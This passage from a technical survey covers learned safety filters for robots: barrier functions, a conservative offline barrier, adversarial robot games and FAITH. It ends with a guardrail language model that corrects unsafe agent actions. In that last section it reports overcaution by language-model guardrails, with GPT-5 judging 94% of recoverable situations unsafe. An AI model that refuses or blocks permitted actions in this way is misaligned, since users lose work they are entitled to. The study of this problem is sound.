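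Switching to the fallback discards the whole proposed action, whereas a barrier filter could remove only the dangerous part. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why the value functions described above are poorly suited to barrier filtering and how to fix them.

Their barrier condition resembles the one Wabersich and colleagues use for linear systems:

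Q(x, a) ≥ (1 − s) Q(x, a_safe),

where a_safe is the fallback's action and both values are measured above a small threshold. With s = 0.15, an action may give up at most 15% of the best available value. Suppose a_safe scores 1.0, sliding the bag along the table 0.9, lifting it slowly 0.7 and yanking it 0.2. The filter passes the slide and refuses both lifts.

A yes-or-no classifier can't provide such a ranking, because its output is close to 1 for every image without a spill and close to −1 for every image with one. The slide, the slow lift and the yank all score about 1 until a spill is almost inevitable, so the barrier filter does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes abruptly.

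The theorem concerns how steep these functions are. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most it can change per unit of distance between two states. Write L_ℓ for the margin function's constant, L_V for the value function's, and L_f for the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

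The proof uses the discounted equation that the learning algorithm solves:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over a of V(x′)}.

The values of two states a distance d apart differ by at most L_ℓd if the present margin is the minimum. If the future value is the minimum, they differ by at most (1 − γ)L_ℓd + γL_fL_Vd, because the states may be L_fd apart after one step. Solving for L_V gives the second term in the bound. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, for example, the value function is at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin function.

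A margin function that changes gradually is therefore enough to make the value function change gradually. The paper concludes that it is also necessary, but an upper bound can't prove that. The theorem also rests on a demanding assumption. With the robot experiment's γ of 0.995, it would apply only if the distance between nearby states never grew by more than about 0.5% per step, and contact between a gripper and a bag can separate them much faster. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the assumptions may fail in a world model and use the theorem as motivation.

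Their remedy, a *gradient penalty*, needs no new labels. During training, it penalises the margin function when its slope at points on the line between a safe example and a failed one differs from a small target. In a simulated car task, the penalty reduced the margin's largest jump between consecutive time steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of classification accuracy.

The other problem is the training data. Reinforcement learning for safety mostly visits states that the cautious fallback policy reaches, and a policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag. The network then has to evaluate the task policy's grasps without having trained on any. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half the practice runs from the task policy. In a test where the arm repeated an unsafe lift, the filter trained without this mixture behaved erratically and let the bag spill in 20% of trials.

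In the car simulation, replacing the switching filter with a barrier filter reduced the average correction by 45% with the gradient penalty and by 13% without it. Both barrier filters were as safe as the switching filters they replaced.

The main hardware test used a policy deliberately trained to grasp the bag in both safe and unsafe ways. Each filter had 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

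| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, no gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switch replaced every spill with a stall but did not increase the number of successes. At the same threshold, LatentCBF permits fewer actions than the switch because it also limits how much an action may lower the value, yet its success rate was twice as high. What the robot does after the filter rejects an action matters more here than how many actions the filter permits. From the position where the policy always chose an unsafe grasp, LatentCBF guided the arm to a safe grasp in all 20 trials, while the switch succeeded in two.

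LatentCBF succeeded in only 40% of trials from the position where the policy mixed both kinds of grasp, and it stalled in the rest. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into states that the demonstrations didn't cover. InteR-VLA's extra demonstrations address the same weakness.

### Deliberate caution about unfamiliar states

When collecting new data is dangerous, a filter may have to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, without trial and error to reveal its mistakes. If it overestimated the safety of a region without data, it would lead the robot there. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) makes the filter pessimistic about such regions by lowering the barrier value itself, whereas a Gaussian process widens its error bound far from the data.

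For each safe state in the recordings, the training algorithm samples random actions and predicts the states they would lead to. It then penalises a soft maximum of the barrier values of those predicted states. If two of them have values of 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty acts almost entirely on the 0.9, the more optimistic estimate. Other training terms keep values high for states that the recordings show to be safe, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unfamiliar states.

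Tabbara and Sibai tested the filter on a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, using either its position or an overhead camera image. The table averages their results for two controllers trained by imitation. A run can count as a success even if the robot hit the obstacle.

| Filter | Position: success | Position: collisions | Camera: success | Camera: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
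| None | 94.9% | 14.1% | 95.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 94.5% | 0% | 73.0% | 11.0% |
| Conservative barrier | 94.1% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The conservative filter lowered the success rate by less than 1 percentage point with exact positions and by 5 points with the camera. The paper's average success rate for the camera task is lower, 79.3%, because it includes a hand-designed controller that reached the goal in only 58% of runs. The researchers didn't run that controller without a filter, so the filter's effect on its success rate is unknown.

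With the camera, the robot also completed more runs under the more cautious barrier than under the ordinary one. A likely reason is that the cautious barrier kept the robot in places where the barrier's estimates were accurate, so it mistakenly refused fewer actions. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the cautious barrier reduced the average safety cost by 60% and the reward by 6%, while the ordinary barrier raised the cost and reduced the reward by about a fifth. None of these tests required a route through safe areas missing from the recorded data, where such caution would hurt performance most.

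### The touchdown game

The filters so far dealt with walls, floors and bags. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an opponent that tries to take advantage of a robot's caution. Two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and the first to reach the opponent's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster is at fault for a collision.

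An attacker can exploit that last rule. Suppose the defender's policy tries to lunge at an approaching attacker. The filter predicts a collision for which the defender would be at fault, and makes it brake. If the braking lasts half a second, an attacker moving at 2 m/s can travel a metre sideways, a third of the width of the field, and run past, so the defender loses without breaking a safety rule. The filter responds the same way every time, so an attacker that has found this trick can repeat it. A defender trained with the filter would have lost this way many times and could have learned to stand where it doesn't need to lunge.

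Wu and colleagues' method, Safety to Competence (S2C), trains the filter before the task policies. A fallback policy tries to keep the robot safe while an adversary tries to make it fail, and a network learns the safety value of each action under this worst case. The finished filter searches for a safe action near the proposed one and uses the fallback if it finds none. Two task policies then learn by playing each other and earlier versions of themselves, with the filter active throughout. Their reward does not penalize them for the filter's corrections. The robots keep the same filter when they compete.

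### Exploitability and the theorem

A policy's *exploitability* is how much lower its payoff is against its worst opponent than the payoff perfect play would guarantee. In rock–paper–scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play guarantees an average of 0. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the worst opponent always plays paper. That opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's average payoff is −0.25 and the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

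Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Wu and colleagues extend Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters to two players. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. If one player had a better safe policy in the original game, a perfect filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged. The player could then do better by switching to it in the filtered game too, so the two policies wouldn't have been an equilibrium there.

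The theorem covers only opponents that also play safely, and it doesn't show that safe play is the best way to win. A policy that wins 90% of its games and loses the other 10% by falling over does better than one that never falls and wins 60%. Wu and colleagues count an action as safe only if it stays safe whatever the opponent does, so even a perfect filter forbids actions that risk a fall to win more often.

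### Adding the filter before or after training

The researchers compared S2C with four ways to build safety into the task policy: ending the game when a violation occurs, a fixed penalty, a penalty that adapts to a violation budget, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They then added S2C's filter to the policies without retraining them. Every policy played against the whole pool. The table gives win rates for the symmetric game and for a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

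| Training | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Attack–defence, no filter | Attack–defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| S2C (trained with the filter) | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter improved safety but barely changed the number of wins. For the policy with a fixed penalty, the share of games with a safety violation fell from 24% to 11%, but the win rate rose by less than 1 percentage point. The filter prevented losses caused by the policy's own mistakes, but the policy then lost most of those games to the opponent. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and made them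 play worse.

The attack–defence results are more striking, though the paper discusses the added filter only for the symmetric game. With the filter, the early-termination policy's win rate fell by 22 points, and its share of games without a violation stayed at about 69%. With the same filter, S2C played 88% of its games without a violation, so the mismatch appears to have hurt safety as well as the win rate here.

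Under the same filter, S2C won 23 points more than the best alternative in the symmetric game and 28 points more in the attack–defence game. These gaps are minimum estimates of the mismatch loss against this pool, but unfamiliarity with the filter may not fully explain them. The researchers saw feints and sudden stops earlier in S2C's training, because the filter kept the robot from falling or running off the field. S2C may therefore also have learned the game better.

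S2C was much harder to exploit than the other policies. Its strongest opponent in the pool won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54–75 points for the other policies' strongest opponents. Some of the pool's players had no filter and played recklessly, so S2C was hard to exploit even for opponents that the theorem doesn't cover. But nobody trained a new opponent specifically to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be higher. The learned filter also didn't prevent every violation, and 10% of S2C's symmetric games included one.

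On a real field, the robots played ten rounds in each role against a person. S2C scored in seven rounds as attacker and held its line in seven as defender. The early-termination policy scored in five and held its line in six, a difference small enough to be due to chance. CPO, which relies on training-time constraints alone, produced a defender that committed no violations in ten rounds but never held its line.

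### FAITH: the smallest change and the least harm

The S2C filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small change now can still greatly reduce later reward, as with the robot that stopped behind the pillar. FAITH also uses this kind of filter but trains the task policy through it, with no safety term in the reward, so the policy can adapt to the corrections.

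On the task with a point between two limits, FAITH scored −220.64 with no violations, close to the best safe return of −219.37. When the researchers trained the task policy without the filter's corrections, the return fell to −230.45 and 2.5% of runs became unsafe. They also froze a finished FAITH filter and trained a new policy through it. On the car-and-circle task, this policy scored 18.46, close to the original's 19.20. A new policy can therefore use an existing filter without retraining it, as long as the policy trains through the filter.

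FAITH also covers states where every action leads to a violation, for instance after somebody has shoved a humanoid towards a bystander. A projection onto the safe actions is then undefined. FAITH trains its filter to minimise

‖a_exec − a_prop‖² + λ × max(predicted harm + δ, 0),

where harm is the worst future violation, negative if the robot will stay safe, and δ is a small margin. Suppose one available action differs from the proposal by a squared distance of 1 and leads to a 5-centimetre intrusion into the bystander's space, while another differs by only 0.1 but intrudes by 20 centimetres. With harm in metres and δ at zero, the filter prefers the less harmful action once λ exceeds 6. The same formula therefore handles safe and hopeless states, with no separate emergency mode. If λ is too small, though, the filter accepts violations even where it could avoid them. At a quarter of the normal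 λ, almost every run of the point between two limits was unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a G1 humanoid with 29 joints that had to follow walking commands without entering a protected area. The comparison filter put a simple barrier on the velocity command of a walking policy trained without the barrier. They ran each controller 4,096 times.

| Controller | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
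| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simple barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simple barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Simple barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At equal safety, FAITH's return was 8% higher than the simple barrier's. Raising the barrier's gain to 1 eliminated this difference but increased the number of unsafe runs from two to about 12. The case for training a filter and a policy together therefore depends on how bad a violation would be.

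In a harder version, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best simple barrier, but its return was 31% lower because it let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected area. Falling doesn't count as unsafe in this experiment, and for a designer who wants to protect a bystander, the lower return is intended. In runs where every controller failed, FAITH's deepest intrusion averaged 15 centimetres, compared with about 17 for the barriers, a small difference given how much individual runs varied. On the real G1, the researchers showed both kinds of response but collected no statistics.

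### Correcting a language model's actions

Language models that act for users often have a *guardrail*, a second model that checks their output and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Blocking is a poor response when the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small language model as a safety filter that supplies a replacement action. The filter learns a safety value from text descriptions of the situation and from what happens afterwards, such as a collision or an overspent budget.

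In a simulated driving task, the researchers measured conservativeness as the share of recoverable situations that a guardrail judged unsafe. Their guardrail scored 1%, while GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, scored 94%. But their guardrail recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover, so its errors were mostly too permissive.

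A guardrail that stopped the car whenever it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before the crash. It completed no more drives than the models did without a guardrail. The correcting guardrail completed the most drives with each of the three driving models tested, although none of them had trained with it. In another test, the correcting guardrail only gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, and the researchers supplied the safe manoeuvre. Successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the guardrail gave advice at 62% of time steps.

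In a smaller test, a shopping agent had a limited number of steps to bring an overfull cart under $50, and a model ran out of steps if it removed the cheap items first. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also managed seven without any safety training. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that shows the real consequences of each action, and many of the tasks people give to language models have no such simulator.
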